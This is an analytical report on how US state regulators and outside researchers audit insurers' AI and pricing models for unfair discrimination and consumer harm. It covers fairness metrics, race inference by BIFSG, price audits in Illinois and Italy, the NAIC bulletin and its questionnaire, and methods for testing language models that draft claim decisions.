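A well-calibrated model gives a ratio of actual to predicted cost near 1 in every group. A ratio of 0.90 for one group would mean that the group costs 10% less than the model predicts, so the insurer is probably overcharging that group.

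In the example, mileage pricing passes perfectly, but the discount-store price does not. The store's customers in group A cost $1,000 against a predicted $1,150, a ratio of 0.87, while those in group B cost $1,200, a ratio of 1.04. Group B as a whole also costs more than it pays. An auditor who used only this test might conclude that group B should pay more, while one looking for proxies would want to remove the surcharge that group B pays most often. Researchers have proved that a model generally cannot satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once when the groups differ in their underlying rates, so a regulator must choose among them however well the model is built.

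Calibration also depends on complete and accurate outcome data. An insurer never learns what rejected applicants would have cost. If the claims department wears some customers down until they drop their claims, as Huskey and Wynn allege, the data will understate what those customers should have cost.

Another approach is to ask whether the firm could have met the same business need with less disparity. US courts generally decide disparate-impact cases in three steps, which *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes for employment law. First, the plaintiff shows a disparity. Second, the employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. Third, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need. For a model, the alternative must have a smaller disparity than the current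 model and comparable accuracy.

Auditors can search for a less discriminatory model by training many models and plotting each one's error against its gap. The models with the lowest error at each gap form a frontier. If the firm's model is on the frontier, reducing its gap will reduce accuracy, but if it is far from the frontier, the firm could have reduced the gap without losing accuracy. Training many large models is too expensive for most plaintiffs, so Cen and colleagues derive a formula that estimates the frontier from as few as seven small ones. They have tested the formula only on synthetic data, and the firm would still have to supply a sample of its training data and the size of its model.

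New York's circular letter expects insurers to look for less discriminatory alternatives themselves, which is sensible because they have the models and the data. But whether an alternative counts as less discriminatory depends on how the auditor measures discrimination. If an insurer replaced the discount-store variable with mileage, it would remove a proxy and predict costs better, but the gap in average prices would widen from $33 to $200.

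### Inferring race from names and addresses

All of these tests need to know who belongs to which group, and insurers rarely record race. The Colorado draft would have had life insurers estimate it by Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). The method starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts for first name and address:

P(race | surname, first name, place) = P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race) ÷ *T*

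*T* is the sum of the same product over all races, which makes the probabilities add up to one. An older version, BISG, leaves out the first name. Federal regulators used BISG in car-loan discrimination cases, though critics complained that it was too unreliable to support penalties.

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and the applicant's first name is equally common in both groups. Four in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents live in the applicant's neighborhood, compared with one in every 10,000 of the country's White residents. The estimated chance that the applicant is Black is then 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%. An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group will label all such applicants Black, including the one in five who are White.

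Xin and colleagues measured these errors among 1.85 million licensed drivers on North Carolina's voter rolls, where people report their own race. BIFSG assigned 81% of them to the right group. But it labeled 32% of the Black voters as White, and 22% of the people it labeled Black were White.

They then assigned each voter the average monthly car premium for someone of the same age, gender and ZIP code, based on quotes for a standard driver of a 2017 Honda Accord. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than White voters' when grouped by self-reported race. To isolate the effect of mislabeling, the researchers replaced each person's premium with the average for their self-reported racial group. When they then compared voters by inferred race, the difference fell to $1.71.

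The reason is that each inferred group is a mixture. Its average is

(*n*₁ × *m*₁ + *n*₂ × *m*₂ + …) ÷ *N*

where *n*₁ is the number of people from the first true group who received that label, *m*₁ is that group's true average, and *N* is everyone with the label. On the North Carolina figures, people labeled Black average $2.08 above the true White average, because many of them are White. People labeled White average $0.37 above it, because some of them are Black. Subtracting one from the other gives $1.71, a reduction of 36%. If mislabeling shrank an approval gap by as much, a true gap of seven points would measure 4.5 and fall below the Colorado trigger.

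With the actual premiums, however, the estimated difference between voters labeled Black and voters labeled White was $3.42, or 29% too large. BIFSG uses the address, so it is more likely to label people Black if they live in mostly Black areas. Premiums in those areas were higher for everyone, so its mistakes were related to the price being tested. After adjustment for age, gender, and local income, poverty and unemployment, the difference was still larger by inferred race ($2.27) than by self-reported race ($1.74).

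| Group compared with White voters | Self-reported race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 |

The design probably exaggerates the effect of address, since the premiums could vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, while a real insurer's prices would also reflect each driver's record and car. Even so, an auditor could not have known in advance whether inferred race would make the gap look too large or too small. Xin and colleagues conclude that such tests are useful for diagnosis but should not be treated as definitive measures of discrimination. They suggest that a trusted third party could hold data on people's race and run the tests without showing the data to the insurer. A regulator could arrange that more easily than a plaintiff.

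### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker applied their methods to the car insurance quotes that ProPublica had collected in Illinois. The data cover 34 insurers and 923 ZIP codes, 104 of which have a non-White majority. Every quote is for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. She would pay an average of $482 a year in the ZIP codes with a non-White majority and $356 elsewhere, a difference of 35.5%. Average claims costs were only 11.6% higher in the ZIP codes with a non-White majority.

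For each insurer, the researchers estimated

log(price) = *a* + *b* × minority area + *c* × log(claims cost in the area) + *d* × Chicago

so that the price ratio between areas with similar claims costs is *e* raised to the power *b*. An insurer had to satisfy two tolerances. The ratio had to stay between 0.80 and 1.25, and the difference in dollars had to stay within 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. All 34 insurers failed, with differences ranging from $34 to $158 a year. But the published confidence intervals show that 17 of them would have passed on the ratio alone. Garrison, for example, charged 9% more in minority areas, which is well within the ratio tolerance, yet its difference of $34 was almost twice the dollar tolerance. Half the verdicts depended on which tolerance a regulator adopted.

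The researchers also found that the standard formulas for the margin of error are wrong for this use, because they assume that prices contain random noise. A pricing algorithm gives the same customer the same quote every time, so whatever the regression fails to explain comes from details of the algorithm that the auditor left out of the model. With a corrected formula, the margin of error ranged from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the standard one, depending on the insurer.

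The correction mattered most in the test for proxies, which compared the weight on local claims costs before and after adding the minority-area variable. Both regressions use the same prices, so treating them as independent overstates the uncertainty in the change. Under that assumption, the change was not significant at any insurer. With the corrected formula, the margin of error was 92% smaller on average, and the change was significant at all 34. The researchers flagged the 16 insurers where the weight changed by more than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves.

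These results are better evidence about the tests than about the insurers. The quotes are from 2017 but the claims costs are from 2012 to 2014, the race variable describes areas rather than individuals, and the regression has only two controls. Insurers may have had lawful reasons for some of the differences. An examiner with each company's own claims data could check those reasons, but would still need the corrected formulas, just as an outsider would.

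### Testing Italian prices from outside

An auditor who can choose the customer's traits doesn't have to infer them. In *Testing software for non-discrimination*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025) invented drivers and submitted 7,680 queries for quotes to a popular Italian comparison website in January 2024. They varied gender, birthplace, age, city, education and other details, and received quotes from six companies. They compared pairs of drivers who differed in only one respect.

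Prices can change between two queries for reasons unrelated to the driver, so the researchers randomized the order of the queries and submitted some identical pairs. In 98% of the identical pairs, the cheapest quotes were within €5 of each other. The table gives the difference in the cheapest quote for several other pairs.

| Drivers compared | Quotes within €5 | Median difference | Average difference |
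|---|---|---|---|
| Woman and man | 89% | €0 | €4 |
| Born in Naples and born in Milan | 10% | €29 | €92 |
| Born in China and born in Milan | 10% | €103 | €118 |
| Born in Morocco and born in Milan | 0% | €125 | €148 |
| Living in Naples and living in Milan | 31% | €147 | €367 |

A driver born in Morocco never received nearly the same price as an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. The gap was wider, at a median of €252, when the researchers averaged the five cheapest quotes. In at least 5% of the pairs, however, the Moroccan-born driver's cheapest quote was lower by €255 or more. One company also offered fewer quotes to drivers born in Morocco. The study repeated a smaller 2021 audit that had found similar effects of birthplace, so the effects were probably not temporary.

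This is strong evidence that birthplace affected the price, because nothing else about the drivers differed. It doesn't prove that the insurers broke the law. European rules forbid surcharges based on nationality, which is not the same as birthplace, and the researchers had no claims data to show whether birthplace predicted cost. They also could not estimate how much real immigrants overpay, because their invented drivers did not match the actual population. The website blocked some automated queries, so the researchers entered part of the data by hand.

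An examiner could avoid the blocking by having the insurer run the pairs on its own system, and could also test claims models that can't be reached through a public website. But application forms in the United States usually have no field for race, so the examiner would have to vary a surname, an address or a shopping record instead. If the price changed, the examiner would still have to decide whether that variable was measuring risk or race.

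## The NAIC bulletin and the AI questionnaire for examiners

Regulators have not agreed on how to test AI for unfair discrimination, so most of their guidance concerns insurers' controls over their AI systems. A state insurance department can ask for a list of an insurer's models and the name of the manager responsible for them without first deciding what counts as a proxy for race. This approach relies on the premise that such documents are evidence of how the systems behave.

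### What the Model Bulletin expects

The Model Bulletin that the NAIC adopted in December 2023 is a template that a state's commissioner fills in with the state's name and statute citations, then sends to every insurer licensed there. According to the NAIC, the law requires at least that an insurer's decisions not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". To reduce the risk that AI will produce such decisions, the NAIC expects each insurer to keep a written program for using AI responsibly, called an AIS (AI systems) Program.

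Senior managers run the program and answer for it to the board or one of its committees. It should cover the whole insurance business, from designing products to paying claims, and every system from design to retirement, including systems the insurer bought from someone else. The insurer should keep an inventory of its predictive models, document how it built and uses them, retest them as necessary and tell customers that AI is in use.

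The insurer should base the strictness of its controls on its own assessment of the risk to consumers. Among other things, it should consider how much a wrong decision could harm a customer and how well it can explain the outcome to them. A model that denies claims therefore needs tighter controls than one that sorts the mail. The insurer should also describe how it detects unfair discrimination, but the NAIC does not specify a test or an acceptable result.

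The bulletin also gives insurers notice of what examiners may request, including the program itself, proof that the company adopted it, training materials, and the thresholds the company uses when it validates a model. Examiners can also ask which AI systems the program leaves out, which is useful because an excellent program might not cover the system causing the harm. They can ask about a particular model "and its outcomes" even if the insurer has no program.

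### The bulletin's legal force

The bulletin is guidance, and its first sentence describes it as a reminder of existing law. An insurer breaks the conduct statutes by treating a customer unlawfully, not by lacking an AI governance program. However, the bulletin also cites the Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Act, which requires insurers to report on how they govern themselves, and the NAIC applies this to their governance of AI. Colorado goes further and requires AI governance documents by regulation.

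By early 2026, 23 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Some other states, such as New York, have issued their own guidance. A department that has not issued the bulletin can still demand documents during an examination, but the bulletin makes the documents more likely to exist because the NAIC advises insurers to keep their records with the examiners' list in mind.

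In December 2025, state regulators were also studying a draft federal executive order directed against state AI laws. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, replied that Congress had explicitly left insurance to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act.

### Four exhibits

The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement turns the bulletin's expectations into a questionnaire. The NAIC called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool until the summer of 2026 (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). The working group released Version 5.0 at the end of August, and the text is in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). The supplement has four exhibits, and states can choose whether to use it and can alter the questions.

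| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | Example of a field |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts of its AI systems and models, and an inventory of models | "Number of AI Systems Currently in Use" |
| B | An account of its AIS Program, as a narrative or a checklist | "Evaluates the risk of Adverse Consumer Outcomes" |
| C | Fifteen details of each high-risk model | "Last date of model testing" |
| D | The source and use of each kind of data in its models | "Facial or Body Detection / Recognition / Analysis" |

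An examiner would normally start with Exhibit A and use the answers to decide whether to send the others. The exhibit divides the insurer's business into 13 areas, including marketing, underwriting, claims and fraud. For each area, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses and how many of them are new. The insurer also counts its AI models, which are the parts of those systems that learn from data, with separate columns for models with a "direct consumer impact" and those with a "material financial impact." Within each category, it reports separate counts for generalized linear models, generative or agentic models (which create content or carry out a series of steps by themselves), and all other models. The examiner can also request an inventory in which the insurer answers, for each model, "What consumer impact does this AI Model have?"

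In the narrative form of Exhibit B, the insurer describes its systems that directly affect consumers. It must say whether a person is involved, "how any exceptions or errors are found and resolved", and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question is useful because if a company halves its claims department and still reports that a person reviews every denial, an examiner has a reason to check how long each review takes. In the checklist form, the insurer gives the document and page number where its program deals with each of 16 subjects, such as complaints about AI. It must show that it tracks these complaints, but it doesn't have to report how many it received.

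Exhibit C covers each high-risk model's version number, vendor, limitations, testing and legal review, and any action regulators have taken over it. The version number could help an examiner match a model to the claims it handled. Exhibit D lists 24 kinds of data, including weather, job history, voice analysis and race. Shopping records, which caused the proxy discrimination in the earlier example, aren't on the list. An insurer would probably report them only if the examiner had named them in the final row, which is for other data the regulator specifies.

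### The pilot in twelve states

Twelve states began piloting the questionnaire in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The pilot was due to run through September, though the NAIC expected some states to finish later. Nathan Houdek, Wisconsin's commissioner and Humphreys's successor as chair of the working group, said in February that the pilot would start with a broad scope to collect as much information as possible, and that the states' experience would then help narrow it (NAIC, 2026).

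In August, Houdek reported that some states had added the questionnaire to market conduct or financial examinations they had already planned, while others had sent it outside the usual examination process. The states met nearly every week to compare notes. Nicole Crockett of Florida's insurance regulator called the process effective and credited the collaboration between states. The NAIC also surveyed the companies that took part.

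Some of what companies and states reported can be inferred from the changes between versions 4.0 and 5.0, which NAIC staff summarize in the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*:

- Companies had often received several exhibits at once during the pilot. The new instructions give an example of when to stop after Exhibit A, such as an examination of claims at a company whose AI has no part in them.
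- The earlier draft used "AI system" and "AI model" loosely. The new one defines both and specifies which of them each count refers to.
- The staff replaced several implied requests with explicit ones, most notably the request for a model inventory.
- Companies using the Exhibit B checklist now have to cite documents and pages, so that examiners can connect each answer to its source.

The draft also included new questions about how insurers explain their models' decisions and oversee models from vendors. By August, the pilot had made the questionnaire clearer but not obviously narrower.

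The working group planned to take comments on version 5.0 of the questionnaire for 30 days in September and on version 6.0 for 14 days in October. The NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026) lists public meetings about the questionnaire on October 8 and November 2. The final version was scheduled for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting in Dallas, where the working group was to meet on November 16.

On the same day, Insurance Journal reported in *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) that the insurance department of California, one of the pilot states, had sent insurers a survey on how they use and govern AI, what part vendors play and how AI has affected their operations. Answers are due on December 30, and the department will hold a public workshop online on December 15. It will use the results to decide whether it needs further safeguards, transparency standards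 or guidance.

### A faulty model in the questionnaire

In the earlier sampling example, an insurer's model got repair estimates wrong for 300 owners of cars more than twenty years old, or 0.6% of all claims. Suppose each of those estimates was $2,000 too low and an adjuster approved it. The insurer could complete all four exhibits truthfully without revealing the fault.

| Exhibit | A truthful answer |
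|---|---|
| A | Claims: one AI system, containing one model with a direct consumer impact |
| B | Managers review the model every quarter, and an adjuster approves each estimate |
| C | The company last tested the model in June, and 99.4% of its estimates were accurate |
| D | The model uses photographs of the damage and data about the vehicle |

The field on testing in Exhibit C begins "Discuss testing model outputs" and suggests subjects such as accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination. The exhibit has no field for the error rate in each group of customers, the size of the test sample or the error rate the company is willing to accept. A company could write that it tests for unfair discrimination every year and leave out the results.

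Premise 2 holds only if the examiner knows where to look, and another field in Exhibit C might help with that. Insurers have to describe the model's limitations there, including its use on data unlike its training data. If this insurer reports that its model learned mostly from newer cars, the examiner has a reason to draw a separate sample of claims for old cars. That sample would turn up about 20 errors in 100 files. But the insurer has to know about the limitation and be willing to disclose it.

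### Who decides which models are high-risk

Exhibit C applies only to high-risk models, and in the NAIC's words, "AI model risk criteria are set by the insurance company." An earlier draft relied on companies' own assessments. At a meeting in December 2025, the Committee of Annuity Insurers proposed stating that these assessments included deciding which systems were high-risk, and the regulators agreed, according to the minutes in another NAIC file titled *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). There is a practical case for letting companies decide, since they know their own models and twelve departments might define high risk in twelve different ways.

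It also gives companies a reason to understate their systems' role in decisions. In the Supplement, a system *automates* a decision if no person intervenes, *augments* it if the system suggests an answer to a person, and *supports* it if the system only provides information. Only models that automate or augment decisions about consumers count as having a direct consumer impact. UnitedHealth says nH Predict only guides care. An insurer that took the same view of a similar tool could classify it as support, leave it out of the consumer columns and rate it low-risk, even if its staff followed every prediction.

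The definitions could also leave out other tools. A system has a direct consumer impact only if it could create "final consumer outcomes". Software that sorts suspicious claims from simple ones, as the plaintiffs in *Huskey* allege State Farm's does, may change only how long a customer waits and how many documents she has to send. A program like PxDx, which Cigna says matches codes without AI, may not count as an AI model because it doesn't learn from data. It could still count as an AI system, which the NAIC defines much more broadly, but it would then appear only in the first columns of Exhibit A.

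The model inventory limits these gaps. It lists what each model does, how it affects consumers and how the company rates its risk. An examiner who sees a claims model with a low rating can question the rating or request Exhibit C for that model. Examiners can also request the company's written method for assessing risk. But they would still have to notice the problem from the company's own descriptions, in a list that may include several hundred models.

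### Materiality is a measure of the insurer's finances

Two of the terms that determine what insurers report come from solvency work. *Materiality* is the dollar amount above which an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position would change. Either the regulator or the company can set it. *Inherent risk* is the "risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting" before any controls. Measuring risk before controls is sensible, since a company could otherwise rate a dangerous model as safe because an employee checks it. But the definition comes from the handbook for financial examiners, who are concerned with losses to the insurer.

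Errors that hurt customers can be far too small to matter to an insurer's finances. The model in the example underpays 300 customers by $2,000 each, or $600,000 a year. If the insurer's materiality threshold were $10 million, the underpayments would reach it only if each customer lost more than $33,000, which is more than most twenty-year-old cars are worth. The errors also save the insurer money, and it would lose from them only if customers sued, a regulator fined it or bad publicity damaged its business.

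The regulators knew that materiality fitted badly. At the December meeting, Miguel Romero of the NAIC's staff pointed out that it "is not an established term for consumer impact purposes". The working group then agreed that any model which automates or augments decisions about consumers has a direct consumer impact, with no dollar threshold. The most important protection against the problem is that Version 5.0 keeps those models in their own columns, so the repair model should appear there however little it matters to the insurer's balance sheet.

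One question in Exhibit B's narrative form covers the development and testing of only "material AI Systems", so an insurer could count the repair model in Exhibit A but reasonably leave it out of that answer. Version 5.0 also dropped the bulletin's term "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers", which measured how severely a bad decision could affect a customer financially. The replacement, direct consumer impact, shows whether a model can affect customers, but not how badly or how many. A regulator could make up for this by adding its own threshold, such as the number of customers affected or the loss as a share of the claim.

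The solvency terms are there because financial examiners use the same questionnaire. The ACLI argued that financial examiners should have a separate one, in a letter published in its *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025). Regulators replied that a company's finances and its treatment of customers were hard to separate, and Romero added that departments lacked the resources for two questionnaires. The insurers' proposal might have served customers better too on this point, because a questionnaire only for conduct examiners would not need a definition based on the insurer's balance sheet.

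### Insurers' objections

Insurers' main complaint is the amount of work. Exhibit A has 13 areas and eight columns of counts, so an insurer may have to report up to 104 numbers. An insurer with 40 high-risk models would have to complete 600 fields in Exhibit C. A national insurer might also have to answer several states, each with its own changes to the questions. The ACLI asked regulators to begin with Exhibit A and request Exhibit C only in limited cases. It wanted to remove Exhibit D, which it called an "overly burdensome manual process".

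Regulators accepted part of this. An insurer can submit an inventory it already has in place of Exhibit A, and a state may accept answers the insurer gave another state if they are still current. The NAIC kept Exhibit D and rejected the ACLI's proposal to leave out algorithms that do not make decisions autonomously. Mary Block of Vermont's insurance department argued that AI can influence decisions people make. She was surely right, since otherwise an insurer could avoid the questionnaire by having an employee approve whatever the model recommended.

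The pilot was also controversial. In *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, eight trade groups asked for another draft to comment on before any state started. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reports their complaint that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, which could apparently face penalties for what it uncovered. The working group held two public meetings on the draft in February 2026. Barbara Richardson of Arizona's insurance department was willing to make participation optional but reluctant to rule out penalties for everything examiners might discover during the pilot. Her concern was reasonable, because a company should not gain immunity for underpaying claims by answering a questionnaire.

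Confidentiality was a main concern of property and casualty insurers. Their representative, David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, noted that examination laws generally protect what a company hands over, while many states give little protection to documents in a rate filing. In response, the regulators removed references to reviews of products and policy forms, and Ommen agreed that the questionnaire fits best in an examination. Some states later used the questionnaire outside examinations during the pilot. Version 5.0 tells regulators to cite their legal authority for each request and the confidentiality laws that apply to the answers, so the protection of an insurer's confidential information still depends on the state.

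Insurers also questioned whether GLMs belong in a questionnaire about AI. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies pointed out that earlier drafts had excluded them. The argument for exclusion is that GLMs are old and readable, and that counting them would make it harder to find the newer models examiners most want to see. The NAIC responds that GLMs can cause unfair discrimination too. The discount-store surcharge, for instance, could easily come from a GLM. Putting GLMs in a separate column meets both concerns fairly well. However, the column for "other" models counts simple decision trees, which an examiner can read, together with large neural networks, so Exhibit A doesn't show how many of an insurer's models are opaque.

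In its *Comment Letter to NAIC on AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (September 2025), the American Academy of Actuaries took a middle position, supporting consistency between states, flexibility for each state, guidance based on principles, and consumer protection. Consistency and flexibility can conflict, because each state that rewrites the questions to suit itself makes the answers harder to compare.

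### Process and outcomes

Consumer advocates have a more basic objection. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice argues that guidance about an insurer's processes does not show what happens to its customers. The repair model supports his argument, because the insurer had a program, a committee, a recent test and an employee who approved each estimate, but it underpaid 300 people. A written policy is also easy to copy, and two companies with the same policy can govern their AI very differently, as an analyst from AM Best told the working group in August. If regulators ask mainly about documents, insurers have a reason to spend their money on producing them.

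In one real case, Unum had filed all the compliance documents that regulators required, and its group later reversed thousands of denials. Premise 5 failed there, but Unum is only one company, and people rather than models handled its claims.

Regulators reply that the questionnaire only helps examiners decide where to look. Under the bulletin, examiners can ask about outcomes directly, and they can always review the files. The NAIC describes the questionnaire as a supplement to its handbooks and expects the answers to affect the "nature, timing and extent of any further procedures". Insurers' lawyers seem to take it seriously for that reason. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a commentary on the pilot, calls a request to complete it "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that may influence what regulators examine later.

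The questionnaire works well when an examination follows. If a state only reads the answers, no one has checked how the insurer treated its customers. The risk of stopping there is greatest with insurers that write well, because their answers give the examiner no reason to continue.

The questionnaire is more reliable for finding badly run insurers than for clearing the others. An insurer that can't list its models probably isn't checking them, and one that doesn't test for drift may not notice it. But an insurer with a complete inventory and a testing schedule could still treat its customers badly.

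The NAIC could narrow the dispute by asking for results in Exhibit C. For each high-risk model, the insurer could report how many decisions the model contributed to, how often staff or appeals reversed them, and the error rate for the groups for which the model was least accurate. Insurers that hadn't tested their models would have to disclose that. Insurers would object to the extra work, but those that had done the tests would already have most of these numbers.

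Regulators could also use the pilot to test premise 5. A state that added the questionnaire to a market conduct examination may have both the insurer's account of its controls and the error rates from the insurer's files. States could check whether insurers that reported better controls also made fewer errors. They would have to pool their results to have enough companies, since one state may have examined only a few.

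## What an examiner can establish about an opaque model

An examiner can learn from the questionnaire that an insurer uses a language model to handle claims, but not how the model has treated customers. Premise 2, that harm shows up in records and samples, is easiest to satisfy when the examiner can follow a decision from the inputs to the result. Nobody can do that for a large neural network just by inspecting its parts, so the examiner has to rely on the insurer's records and the results of rerunning the model.

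### Models that a reviewer can read

State regulators' experience with models comes mostly from rate filings, the documents in which insurers justify their prices. Most of these models are generalized linear models (GLMs), which typically multiply a base price by one number for each factor. If a GLM priced by shopping habits, as in the earlier example, the reviewer would find a multiplier of about 1.08 for the discount store's customers ($1,150 ÷ $1,067) and could ask the insurer to defend it.

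The NAIC (2020) advises reviewers to get every weight needed to calculate the result for any real or hypothetical customer, and to question factors with a p-value above 5%. (The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the factor had no effect.) If concerns remain, reviewers can ask for a rational explanation of why the factor should affect claims, and for a list of the variables that the company tried and dropped. The list matters because a low p-value is much weaker evidence if the insurer tested 1,000 similar variables and kept the best one than if it tested only one.

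Tree ensembles are harder to review. A single decision tree sorts customers by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a reviewer can trace a customer's path through it. An ensemble combines the results of many trees, so a reviewer facing 500 trees that each ask up to five questions in a row would have as many as 16,000 endpoints to check (500 × 2⁵).

The NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) has reviewers rely largely on summaries of the model's behavior. An importance plot ranks the variables by how much they contribute to the predictions, and a partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one variable changes. Averages can hide a fault that appears only when variables combine. If a model overcharged only young drivers with old cars, the plots for driver's age and car's age might each look reasonable. The NAIC also asks for five to ten sample records, with enough documentation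 for the reviewer to reproduce each result.

A draft NAIC manual (2025) for its staff who review pricing models on the states' behalf has checklists for several kinds of model. For a tree ensemble, the insurer must supply a diagram of the first tree in each model, but the complete rules are only "sometimes needed". For a neural network, it must supply plots of how much each input contributed to a prediction, and explain whether a person could reproduce the prediction with an objective checklist. These requirements suit a model that scores photographs of roofs, but the manual has no checklist for language models.

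| | GLM | Tree ensemble | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reviewer can read | Every factor and its weight | Every split, across thousands of branches | Billions of weights that make no sense one by one |
| Support for each factor | Weight, p-value and margin of error | Importance and dependence plots | None, because the input is free text with no fixed list of factors |
| How to reproduce a result | Arithmetic | Software, or the complete tree rules | The same version, prompt and documents, and the answer may still vary |

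Some actuaries think regulators make too much of these differences. Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society told the NAIC's AI working group in July that the transparency of GLMs is overhyped, according to the meeting's minutes (NAIC 2026). He said that once a GLM has more than about a dozen variables and 100,000 training records, a reviewer can see a weight but nobody can explain why it has that value. Liu favors checks that work on any model, such as comparing predicted with actual costs.

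A model with readable weights isn't necessarily lawful, and the NAIC's staff do not test the models they review for disparate impact or for correlation with unlawful characteristics. But a reviewer who has the weights of a generalized linear model (GLM) can calculate how it would treat any customer, including one who has never applied. With a language model, the reviewer can find this out only by running it. The NAIC warns that some items in its GLM guidance may not apply to other types of models, not all of which produce p-values.

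### Four questions about a decision

Suppose a language model helped an insurer deny a claim. The examiner may want to know what the system decided, whether the decision was lawful, why the system made it, and whether it would do so again. Each question requires different evidence.

| Question | Claim file | Logs | Re-running the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system decide? | Only the letter the customer received | The model's draft, before anyone edited it | How often the model gives that answer |
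| Was the decision lawful? | Usually enough for deadlines, amounts and coverage | Whether a person reviewed the draft | Whether similar customers get similar answers |
| Why did the system decide that way? | Only the stated reason | What information the model had | Which changes to the input change the answer |
| Will it decide that way again? | No evidence | Whether the model or its instructions have changed since | An estimated probability |

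Files alone are most useful for judging whether a decision was lawful. If the policy covers a burst pipe and the insurer refused to pay for one, the examiner can cite the insurer without knowing anything about the model. But the examiner will also want to know which other customers the same fault affected, and a single file is rarely enough to show that.

### A denial letter drafted by a language model

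Suppose a home insurer gives a language model the file for each water-damage claim. The model summarizes the notes, looks up the policy and drafts a letter paying or denying the claim, and an adjuster approves the letter. One customer reports that a pipe burst in her kitchen on June 3. The notes also mention a damp patch she had noticed in an upstairs bedroom in March. The model's summary merges the two into a leak that began in March, and its letter denies the claim because the policy excludes slow leaks.

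An examiner who read only the summary and the letter would see a real exclusion, correctly quoted. A careful file review could catch the mistake, because it is visible in the original notes. To find out how the mistake happened and how many other customers it affected, the examiner would need records that an ordinary claim file may not contain.

| Record | What the examiner could learn from it |
|---|---|
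| The prompt, including standing instructions | Whether the insurer directed the model to look for exclusions |
| The model's version and settings | Which other claims the same system handled, and what to re-run |
| The documents the model retrieved | Whether it used the right policy, in the right edition |
| The summary and first draft | Whether the mistake was the model's or the adjuster's |
| The adjuster's edits | Whether the review changed anything |
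| The time the adjuster spent, and what they opened | Whether they could have checked the notes |

The prompt deserves attention because an instruction can disadvantage a group without naming it. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested language models as mortgage underwriters, using prompts written with this risk in mind. One prompt told the model to lower its confidence in an applicant over small things, such as an unusual description of income. Another required a second review that could find new risks but could never upgrade an approval. An examiner who found similar instructions in an insurer's system would know to test whether they disadvantage particular groups.

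The last two records in the table concern the adjuster. Spencer Sadkin of the American Academy of Actuaries told the working group in July that the generative AI he has seen in insurance often condenses the 10 to 20 notes on a claim into a summary. He said there is less need for stronger governance because the adjuster can still read the notes. That holds only if adjusters do read them. An adjuster who approves the kitchen claim after 30 seconds has probably read only the summary. The lawyer Scott Kosnoff has warned regulators about "human drift", in which reviewers get tired or complacent and rely too much on the machine, according to minutes of a March meeting (NAIC, 2026).

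A low rate of edits is hard to interpret by itself. If adjusters changed none of 5,000 drafts, either all the drafts were right or nobody was checking them. The examiner could find out which by giving adjusters a batch of practice claims with errors planted in some of the drafts.

### Running matched claims through the model

An examiner can run a matched-input test to learn how the model would have treated the same claim from a different customer, which logs can't show. For example, if they suspect that the model denies more claims when customers write informally, they can take a set of real claims and write a formal and an informal version of each customer's statement, with identical facts. They then run both versions through the insurer's system and compare the resulting drafts.

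A language model may deny a claim on one run and pay it on the next. According to Liu, this variability is partly a commercial choice by the model's developer. The examiner should test the model with the settings the insurer uses on real claims, even if other settings would give more consistent answers.

Suppose the model always gives the same answer on three-quarters of the claims. On the rest, which are borderline, it denies 40% of the time if the statement is formal and 60% if it is informal. Across all claims, informal writing therefore raises the denial rate by five percentage points (0.25 × 20).

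For a single borderline claim, the number of runs needed for each version is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two chances of denial. The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 94 runs of each version. That is a small job for a computer, but it would only establish how the model treats one customer's claim.

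To measure the effect on claims in general, the examiner needs many claims. If each version of each claim runs *m* times, the number of claims needed is about

7.85 × (*D* + *V* ÷ *m*) ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the overall difference to detect, here 0.05. *D* is the variance of the true effect from claim to claim, and *V* is the variance between runs of the same claim, added up over the two versions. In this example *D* is 0.0075 and *V* is 0.12.

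| Runs of each version | Claims needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 400 | 800 |
| 5 | About 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | About 60 | 1,200 |

Running each claim five times takes a quarter more computing but cuts the number of statements that someone has to rewrite and check from 400 to 100. With one run of each version, the examiner would need about 2,500 claims to detect a difference of two points instead of five.

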